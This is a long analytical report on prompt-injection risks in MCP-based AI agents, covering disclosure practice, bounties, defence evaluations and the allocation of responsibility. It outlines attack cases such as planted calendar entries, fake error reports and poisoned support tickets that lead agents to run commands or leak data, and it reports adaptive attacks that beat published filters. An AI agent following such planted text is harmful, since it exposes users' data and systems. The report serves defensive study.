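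Security staff at large organisations rarely read researchers' blogs for every product they run. They use scanners that compare installed software with the public CVE catalogue and list what to update, so a flaw without a CVE number doesn't appear on the list. Some users can still be alerted through CVEs for individual products, as happened with OX's, but someone has to find and report each product separately.

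BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE* notes that the LayerX finding has no CVE. The finding does have an entry, *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), in an AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry's summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views. A journalist or policymaker may find the entry, but it won't alert a company that has the extensions installed.

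Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaws on its own servers and published CVEs for transparency, even though customers had nothing to do. Users of Claude Desktop Extensions needed a notice more, because they could protect themselves only by changing their own settings or removing a tool, but the usual system for sending notices did not cover them.

The vendor's decision also affects when a flaw becomes public. By convention, researchers keep the details private while the vendor works on a fix, often with a deadline of about 90 days. Pillar's report on Secure Mode led to a patch 53 days after submission. When a vendor says it will not change the product, a researcher has little reason to wait. Publication then alerts users and attackers at the same time, while the attack still works.

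The vendor's decision also affects the reward, since a finding ruled to be intended behaviour usually earns nothing. For a complete report of a critical flaw in Copilot, Microsoft pays $30,000 for code injection, $12,000 for information disclosure and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that contains prompt injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest amount, so researchers earn more if they can show that an injection led to a data leak. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much. Google's rewards for AI flaws also vary by type, with $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

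Flaws that vendors leave unfixed can reappear in other products. Rehberger reported several to Windsurf in May 2025. Google later paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's code and built its Antigravity editor on it. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that the flaws were still there when Google released the editor. Rehberger could not tell whether Google knew about them and launched anyway, or whether the reports never reached the people who needed them. Google began listing the issues publicly only after researchers started reporting them again.

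That list is an option between issuing a CVE and saying nothing, since users can at least learn what the product does not protect them from. The Model Context Protocol project has a similar option for design questions. Its Security Interest Group, which anyone can join, vets security topics and passes them to the responsible maintainers. The group's remit includes process isolation for the STDIO transport and ways for client applications to verify the local packages they start. A problem that the maintainers reject as a vulnerability can therefore be raised again as a proposal to change the protocol, but without the deadline that usually comes with a vulnerability report.

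### The argument over narrow rules

Vendors have good reasons not to accept every successful prompt injection as a bug. A researcher can show that a conventional program departs from its specification, but an AI assistant's specification is roughly to respond helpfully, as tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out. An unhelpful answer may be behaviour that the model has always shown, that nobody knows how to fix and that may not recur. If the underlying weakness is already known, the vendor learns very little by paying for another wording that triggers it.

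The number of reports is also growing quickly. The same essay cites HackerOne figures showing that validated reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 210% in 2025 and findings of prompt injection by 540%. Some of the increase reflects a 270% rise in the number of programmes that accept reports about AI. In May 2026 Google overhauled its rewards for Android and Chrome because AI tools had produced a surge of submissions, many of which were of poor quality or could not be exploited in practice, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Google cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of what they had been, although SecurityWeek reports that it expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million of 2025.

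Those changes concern bugs found with AI in ordinary software, so they are only indirect evidence about reports of flaws in AI products. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* found that the company received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year it offered rewards for them, and that about one in six led to a mitigation. That was close to the rate for its other products. The flood of reports may well have lowered the rate since then, but the figure doesn't support the idea that reports about AI products were mostly noise from the start.

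Researchers object that the vendor writes the threat model and then judges reports against it. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that people must give AI tools deep access to sensitive data to benefit from them, but that providers do not consider themselves responsible when that access leads to a compromise. Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that settles in advance who secures each layer. Cloud computing companies already publish such models, in which the provider typically secures the machines and the customer controls who can log in.

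Narrow rules also work badly for attacks made of several permitted steps. In LayerX's test, reading the calendar, choosing a tool and running a command were all intended behaviour, so a vendor that judges each step separately will find no bug. Microsoft has a better rule for Windows, under which it rates a flaw by the worst result an attacker can get from combining it with intended behaviour. Its example is a flaw in user privileges that leads to remote code execution. Even this rule requires one real flaw, so LayerX's chain might not qualify. But the rule shows that a vendor can assess the whole attack path and still keep a definite standard.

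Microsoft's handling of later reports suggests that such a standard can cover prompt injection. In August 2026 it patched a flaw that the security company Varonis had found in the personal and business versions of Copilot. A specially made link could inject instructions and send out the user's data, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Microsoft could fix this exploit without making the model immune to planted text.

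The vendors' arguments are strongest on payment. A company can reasonably refuse a bounty for another rewording of a known attack, and it can reasonably make an easy patch before tackling a hard design problem. Neither is a reason to leave users uninformed. Anthropic could have kept its ruling on the LayerX report and still warned users, when they allow a tool to run without permission prompts, that a calendar entry might then determine what the tool runs.

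## Design changes that limit the harm, and who can make them

A warning lets users protect themselves but leaves the product unchanged. Software changes can make the model less likely to receive or follow planted text, or they can limit what the agent can do if the model follows it. The difference between these two kinds of change matters most when an attacker can try many times.

### Filters for planted instructions

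A filter scans text before the model reads it and blocks or flags anything that looks like an instruction. Without redesigning the agent, the client application's maker can build in a filter, a tool provider can filter what its server returns, and a deployer can place a filter between the client and the server.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of planted texts and an attacker makes 500 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and on average five do. Someone who can plant text in crash reports or emails can easily make 500 attempts. Removing the agent's command tool leaves it with no tool for running a command, however many texts get through and however the model interprets them.

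Real attempts are not fully independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Presumably some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so repetition helped less.

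The formula also leaves out attackers who study the filter. Narisetty and colleagues describe work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks against twelve published defences, including several filters. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

Filters can also stop legitimate work. *AgentDojo*, one of the test collections Maloyan and Namiot drew on, measures both attacks and completed tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 60.9% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with no defence, but only 32.0% with an injection detector. With spotlighting, which marks outside text instead of blocking it, the model completed 66.2%. But spotlighting was one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and their attacks on it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

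### An audit of a layered MCP filter

A filter's published score can depend heavily on how its developers count. CASCADE, a layered filter for MCP, checks text against fixed rules, compares it with known attacks and can also use a small language model. Its developers released their first results in April 2026 and have since corrected them twice. The current version, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026), reports runs from August on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious.

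CASCADE can allow a text, deny it or refer it to a person. The same run gives very different scores depending on whether a referral counts as catching an attack:

| Configuration | Malicious texts denied or referred | Harmless texts denied or referred | Malicious texts denied | Harmless texts denied | All texts referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the language model | 94.8% | 11.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 68.5% |
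| With the language model | 94.8% | 11.7% | 42.3% | 4.7% | 38.6% |

Without the language model, CASCADE mostly produced approval requests, which people tend to accept by habit. The language model reduced these requests, but it reviewed roughly a third of the texts and took about 2.5 seconds for each.

The test set also made the filter look better than it was. About two thirds of the texts were other texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to tell whether the text was malicious. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE flagged 85.8% of the attacks and 21.1% of the harmless texts. Attacks made up 70% of the test set but would be rare in ordinary traffic. If one text in a thousand were malicious, a filter that flagged just 11.7% of harmless texts would still raise more than a hundred false alarms for each attack it caught.

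Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six other MCP defences, whose scores are not directly comparable. One defence's full set of protections cut task success from 93.5% to 78.4%. Another, MINDGUARD, caught 91.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on only 0.9% of harmless cases. But it reads the model's internal attention patterns, so only the model's provider or someone running an open model can use it.

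### Keeping outside text away from tools that run code

Deployers can often switch off an agent's command tool, and makers can leave it out of products that don't need it. Without the tool, a coding agent can still edit files, but it can't build or test what it writes. Removing the tool also wouldn't have stopped the Windsurf or MCP Git server attacks, which executed code in other ways. An agent could still do other kinds of harm with its remaining tools.

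A less drastic approach is to keep the command tool but never let the agent use it in a session that contains outside text. In a March post on tool labels, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". The post cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out, which together give an attacker everything needed to steal data. A client application can check for such combinations because it has a list of every tool in the session, whereas each tool provider knows only its own.

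The application could also let an agent run commands freely until it reads outside text, and from then on block commands or ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of computer security. In that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the data's level of trust and can no longer authorise actions that require a higher one.

Many useful tasks require an agent both to read untrusted text and to take actions. The web-shop developer may want an agent to read the error reports, repair the code and run the tests, and a strict rule against combining the two would stop it after the first step. Dividing the work between two agents doesn't solve this if the reading agent can pass free text to the other, as Seer did in Tenet's test.

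### Planning before reading

Some designs set the agent's plan before any outside text arrives. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model sees the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values before each tool call. Planted text can still supply a false value, but it can't add a step to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contrasts such architectures with heuristics like spotlighting, which marks outside text and relies on the model not to follow instructions in it.

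CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. That drop is small compared with the injection detector's, although the two tests used different models. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

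The maker of the client application would have to rebuild the agent around this design, and tool providers would have some work too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's result before seeing it, so it needs the result's format in advance. The tool descriptions in AgentDojo and a second benchmark didn't give the formats, so the researchers had to add them. They call this a modest, one-time task, which is fair for one set of tools. Across thousands of independently published servers, it would depend on each provider adding the formats. MCP already has a field for describing a tool's output, and the July 2026 revision allows that field to describe more kinds of data.

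A fixed plan is less useful when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. *PlanGuard* (2026), which also uses an isolated planner, gives the example "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can confirm that paying is the right kind of action, but not that the account number is correct. If a developer asks an agent to apply the repair recommended in an error report, the plan includes running a package, and the attacker supplies the package's name. The interpreter could block any command that contains a value from an outside source, but that would also block commands based on honest advice.

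Some tasks also require an agent to let outside text influence it. If an assistant answers meeting requests, anyone who writes to it can learn when its user is free. The standard in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* is therefore whether planted text reveals anything about the user's data that the attacker couldn't have learned by sending a genuine request. This is more useful than requiring outside text to have no effect.

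CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent harm done through text alone, such as a misleading summary that a person acts on. Its designers showed that data could still leak through side channels.

### Narrow permissions

A tool provider can divide access to its service into separate permissions, so that permission to read a record doesn't include permission to delete it. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends that a client application begin with low-risk permissions and request more when the agent first attempts something that needs them. The deployer or user then decides whether to grant the request.

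The usual default can undo this, because if the server's first request for authorisation doesn't specify permissions, the application asks for every permission the server lists. According to the guidance, this is because a general-purpose application can't know which permissions a particular service requires. How narrow the access is therefore depends largely on how carefully the tool provider defines and requests permissions.

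The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes a case in which researchers showed that text planted in a support ticket could lead agents such as Cursor to expose private tables, because the connected Supabase server had direct access to the database. An account limited to the support tables would have contained the damage even if the agent had followed the same instructions. Some providers offer a simpler restriction, a read-only mode. According to the Model Context Protocol project, about 17% of users have turned on GitHub's read-only mode.

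An agent's permissions can also depend on its task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, that works out which tools a task requires and blocks all others, even if the model requests them.

Progent, a system in which a language model writes such rules and ordinary software enforces them, shows both the benefit and the cost. Its developers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues then tested it three times on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B:

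| Simulated application | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In the banking tests, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing task completion. In the workspace tests, it halved the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks, since the model already ignored the planted text. Overall, the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Deployers would benefit from measuring the effects on attacks and task completion in their own work before adopting such a system.

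The researchers also wrote an attack meant to get Progent's rule-writing model to permit the harmful action. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They acknowledge that their attack may have been weak, and they tested only eight user tasks per application. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds products on the same approach. The result is encouraging, but the test isn't comparable to the sustained attacks that Nasr and colleagues directed at filters.

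### Sandboxes

The MCP guidance recommends running local tool servers in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network, and letting users grant more where a server needs it. A sandbox could have confined the flawed Git server to one project folder even though the server's own check failed. It could also have limited what a stranger could reach by sending a command through an open settings page.

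A sandbox has to enclose the program that does the damage. In the agentjacking study, a sandbox around local tool servers would have made no difference, because the agent ran the attacker's package with its own command tool. A sandbox around the command tool could have kept the package away from the developer's saved passwords and cloud keys. It would also need to block changes to settings files, or an attack like the one on Windsurf could get around it.

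Makers of client applications can turn a sandbox on by default, and deployers can add one by running the whole agent in a container or on a separate machine. Either way, someone must decide which folders and network addresses each task needs. If the limits are too tight, ordinary builds fail and users have a reason to switch the sandbox off. But a planted command can use any access the sandbox allows, including the access an agent needs to publish software. A sandbox also doesn't stop tool calls that use a valid token to act on a remote service.

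### Labels that record where text came from

A client application can tighten permissions after outside text arrives only if it can recognise that text. MCP's existing labels describe tools rather than the text they return. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems. If it gives no labels, the application is supposed to assume the riskier answer. The labels are only hints, because a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. As of March 2026, no client application showed them in its approval prompts.

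Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed additional labels for trust and sensitivity, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project still listed the proposal as a draft in mid-July 2026. The maintainers are also considering whether labels should apply to tool results. An application could use the labels to require approval for later commands, though they would not make the model ignore planted text. Enforcement could also happen in a gateway, such as the one Ntousakis built in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), which intercepts every MCP tool call and uses annotations to control where data may flow.

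A useful label must record who wrote the text as well as which server delivered it. Labeling the fake error report with only the name of Sentry's server would have been accurate but useless, because the label would not have shown who wrote the report's text. Sentry knows which fields its own software wrote and which came from a visitor's browser, so it could label them accordingly.

Labels can also be wrong when they are first assigned. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most systems trust whatever the user enters, even text pasted from a web page. In one system, text without a label counts as trusted. Treating unlabelled text as untrusted would be safer, but it would trigger more approval requests until most providers had adopted the labels.

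### Approved servers: fixed lists and registries

Protocol maintainers could limit which tool servers an agent can use by building an allowlist or a fixed manifest into the official software kits, as OX proposed. Client application makers and deployers can impose such a list without waiting for the kits. This burdens developers whose products let users add any server they like. A list fails if it permits a program that can run other commands, or if the agent can edit the list.

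An allowlist can cover individual tools as well as servers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP in which the client application admits only servers with verified credentials and limits which of their tools the agent can call. Metere developed it so that an agent called Enclawed could use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A company might admit the Gmail server but block its tool for sending messages. The server would still deliver email from strangers, which could contain injected instructions.

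Registries can check servers before listing them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues, which scanned a random sample of 83 servers and found planted instructions in the tool descriptions of 5.5%. That is only four or five servers, so the study shows that the problem exists but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. Review takes staff time and delays honest publishers, and nine of the 11 registries in OX's test did not do it.

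The Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group is discussing whether a change to an approved server should count as a new version, require fresh approval or be treated as a security event. Requiring fresh approval for every change would give the best protection but create the most work. Even a registry that enforced this perfectly wouldn't have stopped agentjacking, which used a legitimate server.

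### What the July 2026 revision changed

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 mainly concerns remote servers. Previously, a server could give a client application a session identifier to include in every later request, and anyone who stole the identifier might be able to impersonate the user. The revision removed sessions from the protocol, and each request now carries the information a server needs to process it. *The New MCP Specification*, a review by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, lists this form of session hijacking among the risks the revision eliminated.

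According to the maintainers' release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may now ask the user for input only while it is handling a request from the client application. Earlier versions only recommended this. A server can still ask for confirmation in the middle of a tool call, and Supabase says in the launch announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that it plans to do so before running a query that would delete data.

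Several changes tighten authorisation. One addresses a "mix-up" attack, in which a hostile login service obtains a code issued by an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client application to check the issuer's name if the login response includes it. Login services are only advised to include the name, so the protection is incomplete. Zavodchik and colleagues also credit the revision with strict rules based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting programs access to data. But Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) notes that earlier versions already established those login methods, and describes the changes as clarifications of familiar practice.

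The revision also deprecated sampling, the feature behind the most successful attacks in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment. New products should not adopt it, but it will keep working for at least twelve months, and the risk will remain until client applications stop supporting it.

Server developers took on new duties in return. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier called a state handle, which the model passes back later. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) warns that planted text could expose a handle, which an attacker could then use as a credential. The attack would work only on a server that breaks the MCP guidance, which forbids treating possession of a handle as authentication and recommends tying each handle to the logged-in user. However, MCP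 doesn't require logins by default, and a server without logins has no user to tie a handle to.

Other features create work for both sides:

- **Request headers.** Each request to a remote server now names the tool in a header, so a gateway can block that tool without reading the whole message. The server must reject requests whose header and contents disagree, or an attacker could get past the gateway.
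- **Interactive pages.** Servers can supply forms and dashboards, which the client application displays in a sandbox. The application can review the templates beforehand, but server developers must keep attackers' scripts out of the content. Even inside the sandbox, a hostile page could show the user a fake request for information.
- **Long-running tasks.** Servers need limits on background work, because an attacker can start an expensive task with one cheap request and then disconnect.
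- **Folder limits.** The revision deprecated "roots", with which client applications told servers which folders to work in. The Coalition for Secure AI had listed roots as support for isolation in January. Developers now have to specify folders in tool parameters or server settings.

The specification still sets firm rules on several of these points, but developers must implement them correctly. Zavodchik and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they conclude that building security boundaries is now "entirely up to the developers". None of the published changes alters how a client application starts a local server, and none separates outside text from the user's instructions in the model's context. The attacks using open settings pages in OX's report and the fake error report in Tenet's study would therefore still work on software that adopted the new version but changed nothing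 else.

### Which party can make each change

| Measure | Protocol maintainers | Client application makers | Tool providers | Registries | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist or fixed manifest | Build it into the official kits | Start only listed servers | Publish packages that applications can verify | No direct role | Choose the servers and tools on the list |
| Sandbox | Turn the recommendation into a requirement | Turn it on by default, including for the command tool | State what access a local server needs | No direct role | Run the agent in a container or on a separate machine |
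| Narrow permissions | Define how applications request more access | Request only what the task needs | Offer narrow permissions and a read-only mode | No direct role | Grant limited accounts and tokens |
| Outside text kept away from command tools | Agree on labels that applications can act on | Block commands or ask the user once outside text arrives | Identify tools that return outside text | No direct role | Remove the command tool where nobody needs it |
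| Planning before reading | Maintain the field for output formats | Rebuild the agent around a fixed plan | Document the format of each tool's results | No direct role | Choose agents with this design |
| Labels for the source of text | Standardise them | Enforce rules based on them | Mark which text outsiders wrote | No direct role | Decide which servers' labels to trust |
| Filters | No direct role | Scan text before the model reads it | Scan results before returning them | No direct role | Add a filter at a gateway and handle false alarms |
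| Registry vetting | Set rules for the official registry | Install only from registries that review servers | Submit new versions for review | Check servers at submission and after changes | Limit staff to vetted sources |
| Safe state handles and logins | Write the rules and test the official kits | Check who issued a login response | Tie each handle to a logged-in user | No direct role | Require logins and install updated versions |

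## Arguments over which party should bear responsibility

Several parties could make most of these changes, so each can argue that another should go first. Their arguments rely on five tests: who controls the faulty component, who knew about the risk, who can fix it most cheaply, who profits from it, and who consented to it.

Suppose an agent platform has a settings page where any visitor can enter the command for a local tool server. The operator chose to put the page on the internet, and the platform's developers chose not to require a login. The developers should have known that the field accepts commands, but the operator may not have known. Adding a login is probably the easiest fix for one platform, but changing the official MCP kits could take less work overall if hundreds of platforms have the same page. The developers may be a company that profits from selling the platform or volunteers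 who give it away. The people whose data is on the server did not consent to any of these choices.

The tests give different results partly because they apply to different questions. Control, knowledge and consent at the time of an attack help determine who deserves blame for the harm. Cost is more relevant to who should act next, since the party that can fix the problem most cheaply may have done nothing wrong. Profit is a weak basis for blaming a company but a good reason to expect it to pay for repairs.

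### Maintainers: a launcher has to launch

According to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), Anthropic and the makers of other MCP frameworks hold client application developers responsible for keeping hostile input away from the function in the official MCP SDKs that starts a local server. Their reason is that the function can't distinguish a program name supplied by the machine's owner from one supplied by a stranger, while the application that calls it can, because it reads the name from a known source, such as a private file or a web form.

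LangChain and FastMCP, two frameworks that build on the kits, gave OX much the same answer. Flyingpenguin reproduces their replies from OX's report. LangChain says checking untrusted input is "the responsibility of the application author", and FastMCP says the transport starts a process "by design". Flyingpenguin also prints Anthropic's remark about a "secure default" as a direct quotation, so it is less likely that OX was paraphrasing.

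Dumbris (2026), a critic who promotes a competing security layer for MCP, accepts in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'* that Anthropic's position is correct "in a narrow technical sense". Dumbris adds that Anthropic could patch the behaviour only by replacing the STDIO transport, which would break hundreds of existing servers. But the maintainers don't need to replace the transport, because a kit could instead require developers to opt in before it starts a program.

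The maintainers show that the application has the necessary information, but not that its developers will use it. OX found that few developers had tried to filter commands, and it got past the filters of those who had, including Flowise, which had done roughly what the maintainers expect. Flyingpenguin, whose author built a rival product, concludes that the argument that developers are responsible has lost much of its credibility.

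Flowise's failure is also a problem for OX's argument, because maintainers writing an allowlist for the kits could make the same mistake and would know less about how each product works.

### Researchers: one default upstream

OX's case depends on how many people would have to solve the problem. If the kits leave the check to their users, tens of thousands of developers must each discover the problem and solve it correctly, and TechTalks points out that many of them are not security engineers. With a safe default, a few maintainers would solve it once. Bustan adds that coding assistants now write much of the code that connects AI services, and that they rarely check whether the underlying protocol is safe. This pattern, which OX calls the "Army of Juniors" effect, strengthens the case for a safe default, but a coding assistant might also switch on a dangerous mode just because the program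 doesn't work without it.

Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, accepts parts of both positions. *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, to Curran, the flaw looks more like an application's failure to check its input than a bug in the protocol. He also warns that Anthropic's stance leaves the flaw to be fixed at "thousands of integration points", so unsafe configurations will persist for years. These views are compatible because the first is about who is at fault and the second is about how hard the flaw is to fix.

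Maloyan and Namiot classify such flaws more strictly. They count a weakness as a protocol vulnerability if it affects every product that follows the specification, and as an implementation vulnerability if someone can patch it without changing the protocol. By that standard, an open settings page is an implementation vulnerability, because a product that starts only fixed commands follows the specification and avoids the problem. But this classification only shows where the flaw is, and maintainers can still have good reason to change a kit that works to specification if its users keep making the same mistake.

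An upstream default also protects fewer people than OX suggests. Windsurf's developers would presumably have turned it off, because the editor is meant to start any local server its user adds.

### Who answers for a donated standard?

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls on Anthropic to take responsibility for "the AI supply chain they created". But OX first contacted the company on 7 January 2026, four weeks after Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation.

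The foundation is a poor target for blame because it doesn't make the technical decisions. In announcing the donation, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project said that the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps full autonomy over its technical direction. The Linux Foundation, which holds the trademarks, told The Stack that no single member can steer a project. Formally, then, neither the foundation nor Anthropic as a company can order a change to the kits.

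Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol work at Anthropic and hold a veto, so it would be misleading for Anthropic to present itself as just one member among many. Donating the protocol also doesn't change the fact that Anthropic designed the STDIO transport and released the software development kits a year before giving them away.

Critics who want future changes can use the maintainers' structure to direct their demands more precisely. The Model Context Protocol project has a Transports working group whose subjects include process isolation for STDIO. The foundation could help pay for the work, since its members include IBM, Salesforce and Cisco as well as its founders. Anthropic has promised to keep investing in the protocol and can change its own client applications without a vote.

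### Tool providers: the model is not theirs

A tool provider usually cannot control which model calls its server, what else the agent has read or which other servers are connected. HashiCorp, whose product Vault stores companies' passwords and access keys, documents this limit in its *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which excludes concerns about the underlying AI model, including its training data and "inherent vulnerabilities".

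The exclusion is limited, because HashiCorp's list of threats includes prompt injection, which it describes as poor input checking that lets an attacker insert instructions for the server to carry out. The list also covers hidden instructions in tool descriptions, tools that change after approval, and hostile servers that override a trusted server's tools. HashiCorp seems to accept some responsibility for what its server does with a bad request, while leaving others responsible for how readily the model makes one.

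That division of control is sensible but hard to apply. A model that has read planted text may send Vault a valid request to reveal or delete a password. The server would have no malformed input to reject, and HashiCorp can't train the model to recognise planted instructions. HashiCorp tells users to validate a model's output before applying any changes, which leaves the remaining work to the deployer or user.

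The objection to this position is that a provider who can't prevent a bad request can still limit what it achieves. HashiCorp knows better than any client application maker which Vault operations are dangerous, and can separate the permission to list passwords from the permission to read them. A similar objection applies to Sentry's reply to Tenet. Sentry could not control how the model handled an error report, but it did know which parts of the report came from strangers. A provider can reasonably reject blame for the mistake of a model that isn't its own, but that doesn't excuse it from offering narrow permissions or labelling outside text.

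### Deployers: a risk they cannot see

The LayerX report revived an argument over whether AI vendors should ship secure products or whether companies' security chiefs should configure them for their own environments. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic places most of the responsibility on the customer. Its spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, said that users keep full control over which servers they enable, so the security boundary is "defined by the user's configuration choices".

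Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, largely agreed. Ben Alta considered it pointless to ask Anthropic to stop agents chaining actions together, because that is their purpose, and compared them to other business software with privileged access. Ben Alta said companies should control which extensions staff install and monitor their use, but that Anthropic should still improve its permission boundaries and its handling of prompts.

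Deployers reply that they can't manage what the product doesn't show them. Geordie AI, a security vendor, notes that staff can install extensions with one click without their employer knowing, and that a marketplace listing may suggest that an extension was reviewed when it wasn't. Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, told CSO Online that AI desktop extensions lack a mature operating system's management of identities and privileges. Fisher compared the controls available to companies to the ropes around a wrestling ring, which do nothing about what happens inside it.

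Anthropic's argument from consent is also weaker in a company than on a personal laptop. An employee who installs a calendar extension and a command tool may have agreed to the risk, but the employer, whose data and network are exposed, may not know about either one. Martinez's term "user" covers both the employee and the employer, though they differ in what they know and what they could lose.

The deployers' case has limits. A company can restrict what staff install and give agents accounts with little access, and one that does neither has chosen to ignore the risk. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC said that Anthropic "does not get a pass", but that organisations should expect young software companies to make such mistakes and prepare for them. Still, a company could not identify the danger LayerX found from a list of installed extensions alone. It would also need to know that one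 agent could use both tools and that the employee had turned off permission prompts, which is information the client application has.

Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, made the most specific criticism of Anthropic. He argued that because the company had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, it could not plausibly claim that unconfined access was simply how agents work. LayerX's Roy Paz told CSO Online that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. The comparison is weakened by a difference that his colleague Eyal Arazi explained: most rival products run inside a browser, which has no direct access to the computer's files, so their makers gave up some capability for safety. Paz expects a proper fix to take Anthropic weeks and require a full redesign. That is a lot of work for Anthropic,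 but probably much less than asking every customer to build the same protection.

### Does sharing responsibility leave nobody acting?

Fisher thinks the blame is shared and that the slow development of standards is part of the problem. Without an agreed way to describe what an agent may do, each AI company can only invent its own rules and patch them case by case. This is a fair account of why the problem arose, but it can also give every party a reason to wait for the standard.

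The kits' maintainers and LangChain refer the problem to application developers, while Cursor, which makes an application, told OX Security that the user must accept a change to the MCP settings. OX calls the result "Fault-Diversion". Each answer is defensible by itself, but together they can leave a person who approves nearly every prompt as the only obstacle to a planted command. OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* also criticizes the replies for moving the risk downstream "silently". This may be the more serious charge, because deployers can't take over a duty if they don't know that someone else has declined it.

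Shared responsibility works better when it assigns each party a task instead of a portion of the blame. For the settings-file attack, the client application's maker can be responsible for stopping an agent from changing which programs start, and the deployer for limiting what those programs can reach. Each is fully responsible for its own task, even if the other also fails.

Some parties lack the staff to do their share of the work. OX reports that many open-source maintainers did not respond for weeks, and advises companies to prefer components with commercial backing. Its own experience gives reason to doubt this advice, because having the money for a fix did not make companies likely to make one. Bustan told Muncaster that Windsurf's security team never responded to the disclosure, and Anthropic responded but declined to change the design.

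### Office macros: a default that took two decades to change

Software makers have changed the defaults of intended features before. Microsoft Office documents can contain macros, small programs that can do almost anything other programs can. Criminals have used macros to spread malware since the 1990s. Ducklin, in *Office macro security*, notes that Microsoft took more than 20 years to block macros by default in files from the internet, although it already offered a setting that did so.

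Until then, Office displayed a warning with a button to enable the macros. Thurrott quotes Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer, who explained that criminals sent files with macros to people who "unknowingly enable them". Microsoft had relied on users' consent and found that it did not protect them well enough.

The new default reached preview users in April 2022. Many organisations kept shared documents on cloud servers that Office treated as outside sources. Their complaints led Microsoft to withdraw the change within 20 weeks of announcing it. Microsoft rewrote its instructions and resumed the rollout that July. Its *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* shows that some business customers received the change only in January 2023, and Microsoft Project users received it in August 2024.

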